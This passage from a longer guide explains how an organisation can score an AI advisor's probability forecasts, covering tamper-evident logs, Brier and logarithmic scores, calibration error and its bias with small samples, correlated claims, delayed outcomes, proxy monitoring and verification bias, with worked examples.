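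*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) guards against changes to a forecast after the fact. A forecaster first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the forecast and a random secret. After the deadline, the forecaster reveals the forecast and the secret, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches, since a changed forecast would produce a different one. Without the secret, an outsider could work out the forecast by trying every possible probability until one produced the same hash. Outcomes come from the system that settles bets on Polymarket, a prediction market.

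The software runs on a public blockchain, but all the forecasting results Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report are simulated. Their tables use the names of real AI models only as placeholders, so the scores don't measure how well those models forecast.

A department could get most of this protection without a blockchain by computing a hash of the day's log entries every evening and sending it to its outside auditor. This would expose later changes to the log but not claims that nobody entered, so the software should also number every piece of advice as the advisor gives it. A gap in the numbers would then show that an entry is missing.

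## Which scores should be computed, and how many outcomes do they need?

A purchasing department can calculate several scores from the settled claims in its log. The choice of score matters because two scores can rank the same advisors in opposite orders. The number of claims matters at least as much, because with 100 claims a perfectly calibrated advisor can easily look 10 percentage points off.

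### What each score rewards and hides

| | Rewards | Hides | With rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Which of the two is at fault, unless someone splits the score | Barely reacts to a tenfold error in a small probability |
| Logarithmic score | The same, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes | The same | Reacts strongly, and becomes infinite if an event given 0% happens |
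| Reliability diagram | Calibration at each probability, as points near a diagonal line | How few claims lie behind a point, unless the diagram gives the counts | Squeezes every point into one corner |
| Expected calibration error | Calibration only | Poor discrimination and the direction of the errors | Puts nearly every claim into the lowest bin |

For a claim with stated probability $p$ and outcome $y$ (1 or 0), the logarithmic score is

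$$-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

Lower is better for the logarithmic score, as it is for the Brier score. Suppose that 1% of shipments get lost. One advisor gives every shipment a 1% chance of being lost, and another gives 0.1%. The second advisor understates the risk tenfold. Its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than the first advisor's (0.00998 against 0.00990), but its expected logarithmic score is 25% worse (0.070 against 0.056).

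A single mistake at 0% or 100% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other claims are. Current models make such mistakes. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for their confidence on three sets of test questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. A department that uses the logarithmic score should therefore set limits beforehand, such as 0.5% and 99.5%, and move more extreme probabilities to the nearest limit.

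Research on AI models most often uses the expected calibration error. It sorts claims into bins by stated probability, typically ten or 15 of equal width, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k w_k\,|\bar p_k-q_k|$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average stated probability in bin $k$, $q_k$ is the share of its claims that proved true, and $w_k$ is the bin's share of all claims. The result is easy to read, since 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points. But errors within a bin can cancel out. If half the claims in the lowest bin say 1%, the other half say 9%, and 5% of each half prove true, the bin's gap is zero.

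The calibration error also ignores discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the error is zero for any model that, much like advisor A above, always states its overall accuracy. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a milder case of this in small, older models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They compared the models' stated confidence with a second measure, the agreement among ten answers to the same question.

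| Source of the confidence (842 questions) | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model stated | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lower calibration error because it stayed close to the base rate of 28%. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones twice as well, which gave it the better Brier score. A department that chose by calibration error would pick the less useful measure.

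A reliability diagram plots the share of claims that proved true against the stated probability. Points fall below the diagonal where the probabilities were too high and above it where they were too low. The diagram is the only one of the four that shows where on the scale an advisor goes wrong. The guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that such diagrams often include the number of forecasts behind each point. A department with a short log should always include this number.

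### Why a calibrated advisor looks miscalibrated

Suppose an advisor is perfectly calibrated and has 100 settled claims, ten in each of ten equal bins. In the bin from 70% to 80%, about 7.5 of the ten claims should prove true. The actual number might be six or nine, and it can never be 7.5, so there is always some gap. With $n$ claims and a true rate of $q$, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

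$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With ten claims in each bin, the observed frequencies of a perfectly calibrated advisor would differ from its stated probabilities by chance, on average by about 13 percentage points in the middle bins and about six in the outermost ones. The average over all ten bins is about 10 points, so a report on this advisor would give a calibration error of about 0.10, although the true error is zero. With 1,000 claims in total, it would still be about 0.03.

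The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps can't cancel between bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated perfectly calibrated models with confidence scores like those of real image classifiers and found the same upward bias. The bias was largest for the best-calibrated models. A new advisor may therefore look worse than its predecessor only because its record is shorter.

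One remedy is to simulate the scores a calibrated advisor would get. A computer takes the 100 stated probabilities, randomly generates an outcome for each one at that probability, and calculates the calibration error. It repeats this several thousand times. If the advisor's real calibration error is no larger than most of the simulated ones, the log contains no good evidence of miscalibration. The simulation can also provide a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram, showing how far the points might stray by chance.

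Using fewer bins also helps. With five bins, the gap due to chance in the example falls from 10 points to 7, and with 20 bins it rises to 14. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of claims give less biased results than bins of equal width. For many AI advisors, grouping claims by the exact number stated is simpler still. Dai and Wang's models used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of its answers, so a department could check that value long before it could check the others.

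The number of bins can change what a reliability diagram seems to show. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, changing from nine bins to ten or 11 drastically alters the diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The paper proposes setting the bins from the data, assuming that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower true frequency. If 12 of 20 claims at 60% proved true but only ten of 20 at 70%, the method merges the two groups into one of 40 claims with a rate of 55%. It keeps merging neighboring groups until the rate never falls as the stated probability rises. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at Niamey, this put all rain probabilities from about 40% to 81% into a single group, in which it rained 48% of the time.

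Roelofs and colleagues use the same assumption differently, to choose the number of bins. They increase the number of equal-size bins one at a time and stop just before a more confident bin has a lower rate than a less confident one. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies this method to language models.

A department can also subtract the expected effect of chance. For squared gaps, each group's corrected miscalibration is

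$$(\bar p_k-q_k)^2-\frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{n_k-1}.$$

In the earlier example of 20 claims, seven of the ten at 90% proved true, so the squared gap is 0.04. The correction subtracts 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, leaving 0.017. Three of the ten claims at 30% proved true, so their squared gap of zero becomes −0.023. The average of the two corrected values is slightly below zero, so chance alone could explain the whole miscalibration of 0.02.

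*V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a recalibration rule from some of the claims and measures how much the rule improves the score on the others. A badly learned rule can only lower this estimate, so the method is more likely to miss real calibration errors than to report false ones. The estimate also roughly indicates whether correcting the advisor would help, which is what a department wants to know.

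The choice of bins affects the size of the calibration error more than it affects comparisons between advisors. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a model's error rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with 20, but its original confidence scores did worse than two recalibrated versions under every binning rule. A department can compare advisors fairly safely if they judged the same claims and it uses the same bins for each.

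### How many claims are enough?

The easiest case is a group of $n$ claims with the same stated probability. If such claims are true at a rate $q$, the standard error of the observed share of true claims is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is how much that share typically varies by chance. For 100 claims and a true rate of 80%, it is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$, or four percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an observed share of 80% is compatible with true rates from about 72% to 88%.

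Suppose the department wants to know whether claims stated at 80% are really true only 70% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of accusing a calibrated advisor and wants an 80% chance of catching a bad one. The number of claims it needs is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx137.$$

Halving the gap to five points raises the number of outcomes needed to about 530. The error rates apply to a single test run after a number of claims fixed in advance, not to a test repeated weekly.

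Checking the whole scale takes far more claims, because the error could be anywhere on it. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, samples of fewer than 500 reliably revealed only calibration errors above 10 points, and finding a two-point error took more than 10,000.

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of each size for a conventional statistical model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and drew a calibration curve for each study.

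| Patients per study | Spread of the 100 curves at most probabilities |
|---|---|
| 233 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 5 to 10 points |

With only 100 patients, the observed rate at a predicted 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues chose 949 patients as a sensible target for this model because more than doubling that number brought only a small gain.

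They also discuss a common rule of thumb that calls for at least 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it did not. They consider it only a starting point, but it shows why forecasts of rare events are hard to check. If 2% of shipments get lost, a department needs about 10,000 shipments to see 200 losses.

Comparing two advisors takes far fewer outcomes if both judge the same orders. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference in score on each question instead of comparing two averages, because much of the luck then cancels out. Suppose 80% of a set of claims are true, and one advisor gives every claim an 80% chance of being true while the other gives 70%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.01. With the same error rates as before, detecting that difference would take about 500 shared claims, or about 6,500 claims per advisor if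 they judged different ones. A department considering a change of advisor should therefore run both on the same orders for a while.

### Claims about the same project

These numbers all hold only if the claims are independent, and claims in an organization often aren't. An advisor might make ten claims about the launch of a new pump, covering parts such as its castings, seals and motors. If the engineers change the design, most of the parts will be late together.

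Let $m$ be the number of claims per project and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two claims in the same project. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Each claim then adds not only its own variance to the total but also a share $\rho$ for each of the other $m-1$ claims. The effective number of claims is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

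With ten claims per project and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A log of 100 claims then carries only as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 7.7. The test that needed 137 claims now needs about 507, from 51 projects. Adding claims about the same projects soon adds little information, because at this correlation a project can't count as more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, independent claims.

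The 0.3 is only an assumption, and a department has to estimate the figure from its own log. Miller shows that the effect can be large in tests of AI models. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can make this correction, but only if the log records which project each claim belongs to.

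### One record or several?

The department could pool all its claims into one record or keep a separate record for each topic. Pooling gives a larger sample but can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the advisor assigns a probability of 80% to each of 200 claims, half about deliveries and half about prices, and 90 of the delivery claims and 70 of the price claims prove true. The pooled record shows 160 true claims out of 200, or 80%, although the advisor's probability was ten points too low for deliveries and ten points too high for prices. According to the working group's guide, a pooled result also mainly reflects the most common kind of case. If nine in ten claims concern routine deliveries, the department can learn little about the rest from the overall score.

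Separate records avoid this but may contain too few cases to trust, especially for fitting a detailed correction. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fitted a separate correction for each category of decision, using 1,065 decisions in total. A rule with one adjustable number per category cut the average calibration error from 0.143 to 0.073. A flexible curve per category cut it only to 0.108, probably because there were too few cases to fit the curve well.

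Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. The estimate for a topic is a weighted average of its own record and the overall record:

$$\text{estimate}=w\,q_{\text{topic}}+(1-w)\,q_{\text{all}},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims on the topic, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome and $\tau$ is the typical difference between a topic's true rate and the overall rate. Suppose that 75% of all claims stated at 80% prove true, and that topics typically differ from this by five percentage points. Suppose also that the advisor has made ten such claims about customs clearance, and five were true. The weight on the customs record is 0.12, and the estimated rate for customs claims is 72%. If 100 of 200 customs claims had proved true, the weight would be 0.73 and the estimate 57%.

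A small record thus barely moves the estimate, while a large one mostly determines it. The weak point is $\tau$, which a department with 30 topics can estimate from how much the topics differ, but one with three or four has to guess. Partial pooling can also delay the discovery of a topic on which the advisor is bad, because it pulls early poor results toward the average.

### What an error costs

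So far, a ten-point error has counted the same wherever it occurs, but some errors cost more than others. Suppose that inspecting a batch of castings before shipment costs $10,000 and prevents a $50,000 loss if the batch is defective. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* sets out the standard model for such choices, including the earlier express freight example. Protection that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ is worth buying when the chance of the event exceeds $C/L$, which is 20% here.

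As before, an error costs money only if it puts the stated probability on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Stated chance of a defect | True chance | What the department does | Cost of the error per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | Skips an inspection it should make | $2,500 |
| 25% | 15% | Makes an inspection it should skip | $2,500 |
| 2% | 12% | Rightly skips the inspection | $0 |
| 60% | 70% | Rightly makes the inspection | $0 |

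In the first row, the expected loss without an inspection is 25% of $50,000, or $12,500, which is $2,500 more than the inspection costs. Each of the four errors adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

The Brier score gives every decision threshold equal weight. If $p$ is the stated probability, $q$ the true one, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the error costs $L(p-q)^2/2$ on average, where $L$ is the loss. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which is why it penalizes errors about rare events so heavily. Either score is reasonable for an advisor whose claims inform many different decisions. A purchasing department, however, may have only two thresholds that matter, 20% for inspections and 30% for express freight.

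Brown's data show how a better overall score can hide an expensive error. Two experienced forecasters gave probabilities of aircraft icing near large US cities. Their forecasts for the next eight hours had a better Brier score (0.17) than their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead (0.21). The outlooks were close to calibrated, but when the forecasters gave a 50% chance of icing in the next eight hours, it occurred only about 25% of the time. Someone for whom protection is worth buying when the chance of icing is above 40% would have bought it each time and usually not needed it.

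A scorecard should therefore show the claims near each threshold separately, with how many there were, what share proved true and an interval for that share. Riley and colleagues describe precision around decision thresholds as the bare minimum. The groups should begin and end at the thresholds. A group from 10% to 30% would mix batches that the department inspects with batches that it doesn't, and overestimates on one side of the threshold could cancel out underestimates on the other.

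Even near one threshold, a department needs about 114 claims stated at 15% to establish, with the usual error rates, that the true rate is 25%. If it skipped inspections until then, it would lose about $285,000, or $2,500 per claim. If the true rate is 15%, each unnecessary inspection also wastes $2,500, so the two mistakes are equally expensive. If 15% and 25% are the only plausible rates, the department should therefore start inspecting as soon as 25% looks more likely, without waiting for firm proof.

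## What can be known before outcomes arrive?

All these scores need outcomes, and a department may have to act on an advisor's claims for months or years before it has any. The blind period is the time between a decision and the outcome that would test the advice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical lengths. Customers report card fraud within days or weeks, but the record of a month's payments takes 120 to 180 days to complete. Loan defaults take 12 to 36 months to appear, and clinical outcomes take months or years. The outcome of a strategic decision, such as an acquisition, can also take years.

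Long waits for outcomes are especially a problem with AI advisors. If outcomes take six months and the vendor updates the model every four, the department will never have any outcomes for the version it is using.

### Why the first outcomes mislead

Suppose a company starts 100 projects on the same day, and its advisor gives each a 30% chance of failing within a year. After six months, 15 have failed. The other 85 are still running and can't count as successes until the year is over. Anyone who scores only the settled forecasts will therefore wrongly conclude that the true failure rate was 100%, not 30%. If the risk is steady, a 30% chance of failure over a year implies about 16 failures in the first six months, so the 15 observed are consistent with the advisor's forecasts.

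The direction of the error depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim had been "this project will finish within a year", all the claims settled early would have come true.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Scoring the settled forecasts made events seem to happen more often than forecast, and this gap disappeared only after every deadline had passed.

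The effect also appears in the 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled Metaculus questions that Lehmann collected. Only 35 of the questions had settled early and had deadlines that had not yet passed, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The bias would be much larger in a new claim log, which may contain only early settlements. It can also hide a fault, because an advisor that exaggerates the risk of failure will look better calibrated in a log with too many failures.

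Sorting claims by how soon the event happened causes a similar problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look miscalibrated within these groups.

### Whole cohorts and open cases

The simplest remedy is to leave a claim out of the score until its deadline has passed, even if it has already settled. The department then scores everything it logged in a given month together. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, give a formula for this. For failure within a time $t$, such as 12 months, it is

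$$\text{Brier}(t)=\frac{1}{n(t)}\sum_{i:\,C_i\ge t}\bigl(p_i(t)-y_i(t)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $C_i$ is the time since project $i$ started, $p_i(t)$ is the stated probability that it fails within $t$, and $y_i(t)$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. The sum covers only the $n(t)$ projects that started at least $t$ ago. The 12-month score therefore leaves out a project that started six months ago, even if it failed after two. Because $C_i$ depends only on the start date, a project's outcome can't affect whether it counts.

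The drawback is that scoring forecasts can take decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake sequence of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the published chance of an earthquake above 6.7 was less than 10%, but nobody can properly score the whole set of forecasts until 2038. Lehmann points out that publishing a probability for each year would have avoided this wait.

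An advisor can forecast the same event over several periods, so that some of its forecasts can be scored early. If it gives each of 100 projects an 18% chance of failing within six months and a 30% chance within 12, the department can score the six-month forecasts at month six. If 15 projects have failed by then, the difference from the expected 18 is well within the range of chance. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* uses a similar check on 41 questions about when something would happen. Seven had settled, six of them earlier than predicted. Those seven can't show on their own that forecasters expected events too late, because events that happen early are the first to be counted. The paper therefore also checks how many of all 41 questions were expected to settle by then. Forecasters had given four of them a 25% to 50% chance of doing so, and one of the four did, which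 is consistent with those forecasts.

Survival methods, which medical researchers developed to study patients who are still alive when a study ends, also use the open cases. Suppose the company started another 100 projects a year ago. Of these, 20 failed in the first six months and 16 of the remaining 80 in the next six. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance of surviving each stage from all the projects that reached it, then multiplies the results. In the two groups together, 165 of 200 projects survived the first six months, and 64 of 80 survived the second:

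$$\frac{165}{200}\times\frac{64}{80}=0.66.$$

The estimated failure rate is 34%, with a standard error of about four points, so it is compatible with the advisor's 30%. Counting only settled claims would give 51 failures out of 115, or 44%. The 34% estimate assumes that the newer projects will fail at the same rate in their second six months as the older ones did.

Canceled projects need separate treatment. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are canceled before any has failed, and 12 of the other 60 then fail. Kaplan–Meier gives a failure rate of 20% because it treats the canceled projects as if they could still have failed later. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* recommends the cumulative incidence function, which would give 12%, the share of all 100 projects that failed. That figure is right if a canceled project counts as "did not fail", but 20% is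 right if the settlement rule voids claims about canceled projects.

Researchers can also give extra weight to some of the known outcomes to stand in for the missing ones. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains that this makes up for the scarcity of late observations. But wrong weights can make a biased model score better. Kvamme and Borgan compared two models that predicted when customers would leave a music streaming service. One ignored customers whose outcomes were still unknown, which biased it toward predicting that people would leave. It still got the better weighted score at long horizons. A department that can wait until every outcome in a cohort is known doesn't need to estimate weights.

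### Milestones and old questions

Before the outcome arrives, a department can ask the advisor for claims about earlier steps. For an order due in six months, the advisor might also state the chance that the foundry will finish the mold by the end of next month. These claims settle quickly and can reveal gross miscalibration, but good results on them may not carry over to the final claim. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts beat the local average on the same day but did worse than it eight days ahead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found few scored forecasts that looked more than about a year ahead. In the available data, people overestimated the chance of a "yes", and the bias seemed to grow with the horizon. A project can also pass every design review and then fail because nobody buys the product.

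Another shortcut is backtesting, which means giving this year's advisor last year's questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which the answers can leak. For example, suppose a test in 2025 included the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. A model with access to the test date can therefore deduce from the question's inclusion that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another had settled early and revealed their answers in this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed, as the cohort rule also requires.

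Search tools leak answers too, even when limited to old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. A purchasing department has more control because it can give the advisor a saved copy of last year's supplier files.

### Logical consistency and agreement between models

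An advisor's probabilities for related claims must be consistent with each other. If it gives an order a 70% chance of arriving late and a 50% chance of arriving on time, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%. The errors in the two numbers must then total at least 20 percentage points. The department knows this before the order is due, although it can't tell which number is wrong.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases such checks on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability exactly when nobody can construct bets against it that win whatever happens. In the example, someone could charge the advisor 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the order is late, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it is on time. The advisor would spend $1.20 and always get $1 back. A computer can find the largest guaranteed loss for any set of claims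 without knowing any outcomes. Andrews stresses that a model can pass every such test and still have terrible beliefs.

On some consistency checks, models that are more consistent also forecast more accurately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) reports results from ten checks on models of that time, such as GPT-4o, using two sets of questions with known answers. One check tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. Models that did better on it also had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets. For the simpler check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link is that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Even a high correlation only helps to rank models,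 and doesn't show whether the events to which an advisor gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

An advisor can also pass several of the consistency checks by giving every claim a 50% chance, which requires no knowledge of the claims. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

Newer systems can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce inconsistencies in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. One method removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. Their own method, a smaller model that reads the forecaster's reasoning, cut inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the score by 9.3%. But they trained it partly on questions with known outcomes,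 which a department doesn't have while it waits for its first results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled simple consistency tests reliably. If so, passing one is even weaker evidence of which advisor to trust.

Comparing two advisors works much like a consistency check. If one gives a claim 80% and the other 50%, their errors add up to at least 30 percentage points, so a buyer has good reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models trained on similar text and reading the same supplier emails can make the same mistake.

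### Labels and scores that come from AI

A department could have an AI system read project reports and label each open project as failing or on track. These surrogate labels are guesses about outcomes that haven't happened yet. Researchers have measured error rates of about 5% for AI systems that settle forecasting questions, but those systems were looking up outcomes that were already determined, so the rates don't apply to surrogate labels.

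Suppose the labeling system flags 80% of the projects that will fail and 10% of those that won't. If 15% of all projects will fail, it flags 20.5% of them all (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1), so an advisor that correctly predicted 15% would seem to underestimate the risk. The department can correct for this if it knows both error rates, but it can learn them only from projects that have ended, and the rates may change. If the labeling system and the advisor use the same optimistic reports, they will tend to be wrong about the same projects.

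Some monitoring software estimates performance from the advisor's own confidence. If the advisor is calibrated, a claim with stated probability $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$. Averaging that over all open claims gives an estimated score before any outcomes are known. For an advisor that gives every claim 90%, the estimate is 0.09. If only 70% of the claims prove true, the real score is 0.25, but the estimate stays at 0.09 because it is only valid if the advisor is calibrated, which is what the department wants to test.

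If past outcomes have shown that an advisor is calibrated, and only the mix of easy and hard cases has changed, the estimate can indicate how accurate the advisor is likely to be on the new mix.

### A test on 590,540 payments

Solozobov tested how much such substitutes, often called proxies, can detect, using data on 590,540 online payments made over 182 days. About 3.5% of the payments were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data and then monitored it over five later periods. The monitors tracked changes in the model's inputs, such as payment amounts, and in its scores and uncertainty, without using the fraud labels.

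Solozobov then altered the later data in three ways. The last column of the table gives the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On the unaltered data, the score was 0.142 in the last period.

| Alteration | Periods in which the monitors reacted | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
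| Noise in the inputs and changed fraud labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Changed fraud labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The monitors reacted most strongly to the noise alone, which did the least harm. They missed the third change, which made the model useless. In that case, Solozobov relabeled more and more frauds as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

Neither result is very surprising. The five out of five came from large artificial disturbances, and Solozobov counted a reaction by comparing each period with the same period without the disturbance. A real department can't make that comparison because it has no undisturbed version of the same period. The zero out of five was certain from the start because the monitors received exactly the same data as before.

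Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, using a score for how well the available evidence supports decisions. Even with no change in the data, the score fell from 0.51 on day 30 to 0.04 on day 180. But this decline comes largely from decay rates Solozobov chose, so it doesn't show how quickly a real scorecard goes out of date.

The failure in the third case would apply to any monitor that uses only inputs. Suppose a foundry's emails say "on schedule", and 20% of such orders arrive late. Then the foundry starts to favor a bigger customer. Its emails stay the same, but now 50% of the orders arrive late. The advisor reads the same kind of emails and still says 20%. Everything the monitor receives, including the advisor's probabilities, follows the same pattern as before. Therefore

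$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{link changed})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{link unchanged}).$$

Before outcomes arrive, a monitor can detect a change in calibration better than chance only if the change leaves some trace in the data the monitor receives, such as a new tone in emails. Without a trace, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate will also raise the alarm 5% of the time after the change, whatever its design.

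A few outcomes can be enough to distinguish the old rate of late deliveries from the new one. If the department checks 20 deliveries and raises an alarm when eight or more are late, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm at the old rate and an 87% chance of detecting the new one. Early outcomes are therefore worth some expense.

### An honest interim scorecard

Before all the outcomes are in, a scorecard should show each cohort separately. For the two groups of projects above, it might look like this:

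| Projects started | Number | Failed so far | Failures expected by now | Still open | 12-month Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 100 | 36 | 30 | 0 | 0.234 |
| Six months ago | 100 | 15 | 18 | 85 | Available in six months |

Leaving the score empty matters because a number based on the 15 early failures would be wrong. The scorecard should also show the share of claims that are ready to score (here, half) and the age of the newest of those claims (here, a year). Solozobov calls these measures completeness and freshness, and a department can calculate both from its log. If the vendor has replaced the model since those claims were made, the scorecard should show that the current version has no 12-month record yet.

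Proxies belong in a separate part of the scorecard. Solozobov combines them with completeness and freshness into a single score, which a manager could easily mistake for a measure of accuracy. There is also little evidence on how well proxies work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine had evaluated it in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. Each proxy should therefore come with a note on what it can't detect. For the foundry, the note might read: "Supplier emails look the same as last quarter. This check cannot show whether 'on schedule' still means what it did."

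## What if only some claims are checked?

Waiting longer doesn't help if nobody looks up the outcome. Suppose the purchasing advisor also reads invoices and gives each one a probability of charging the prices agreed in the contract. The truth is already in the files, but a buyer needs half an hour to compare an invoice with its contract, so the department checks only some of them. (Outcomes that never come to exist are a different problem, because no amount of checking can recover them.)

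People rarely choose at random what to check. Buyers might check only surprising claims, such as a warning about a supplier they trust. They might open the files only after a budget overrun, and so mainly find the failures that caused trouble. Or they might check the claims they already doubt, for reasons they never write down. In each case, the checked claims differ from the unchecked ones, which causes verification bias. The department can correct for this only if it knows what led to each check.

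### From diagnostic tests to invoices

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because a definitive test is often too risky or expensive to give to everyone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which 1,000 men had a physical examination and a blood test for prostate cancer. Only 145 met the criterion for an ultrasound and biopsy, and 54 of those never had them. If the first tests missed a cancer, the study would probably miss it too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only people with positive results get the definitive test, the test being studied seems to catch a larger share of sick people than it really does, and to clear a smaller share of healthy people.

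Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. It assumes that among people with the same initial test result, those who had the definitive test are as likely to be sick as those who didn't. Researchers can then estimate how many people without the definitive test are sick and include them in the results.

The same method works for invoices. Suppose the advisor gives 1,000 invoices an 80% chance of charging the agreed prices. The advisor is right less often about large contracts, which have complicated price lists. Buyers check most of the large contracts and few of the small ones.

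| | Claims | True | Checked | True among the checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large contracts | 200 | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) | 108 (60%) |
| Small contracts | 800 | 680 (85%) | 80 (10%) | 68 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 260 (26%) | 176 (68%) |

The log shows that 68% of the checked claims were true, so the advisor looks 12 points overconfident, although its 80% is right for the whole set. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each checked claim by its probability of being checked. A large contract with a 90% chance counts as 1.11 claims, and a small one with a 10% chance counts as ten:

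$$\frac{108/0.9+68/0.1}{180/0.9+80/0.1}=\frac{800}{1000}=80\%.$$

Begg and Greenes's method gives the same answer here. It assumes that 60% of the 20 unchecked claims about large contracts are true, and 85% of the 720 unchecked claims about small ones. (The department should still report the two sizes separately, since the advisor is overconfident about one and underconfident about the other.)

Weighting works only if every kind of claim has some chance of being checked. If buyers never look at small contracts, no weight can replace the missing outcomes. Checking only a few may not be enough either. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives, meaning sick people whom the first test missed. Suppose only 100 of 7,000 people with a negative result had the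 definitive test. Each of the 100 would represent 70 people, so one more missed case among them would add 70 to the estimated number of missed cases. For the invoices, one different result on a small contract changes the estimate by one percentage point, while one on a large contract changes it by about a tenth of a point.

### Which part of the scorecard goes wrong

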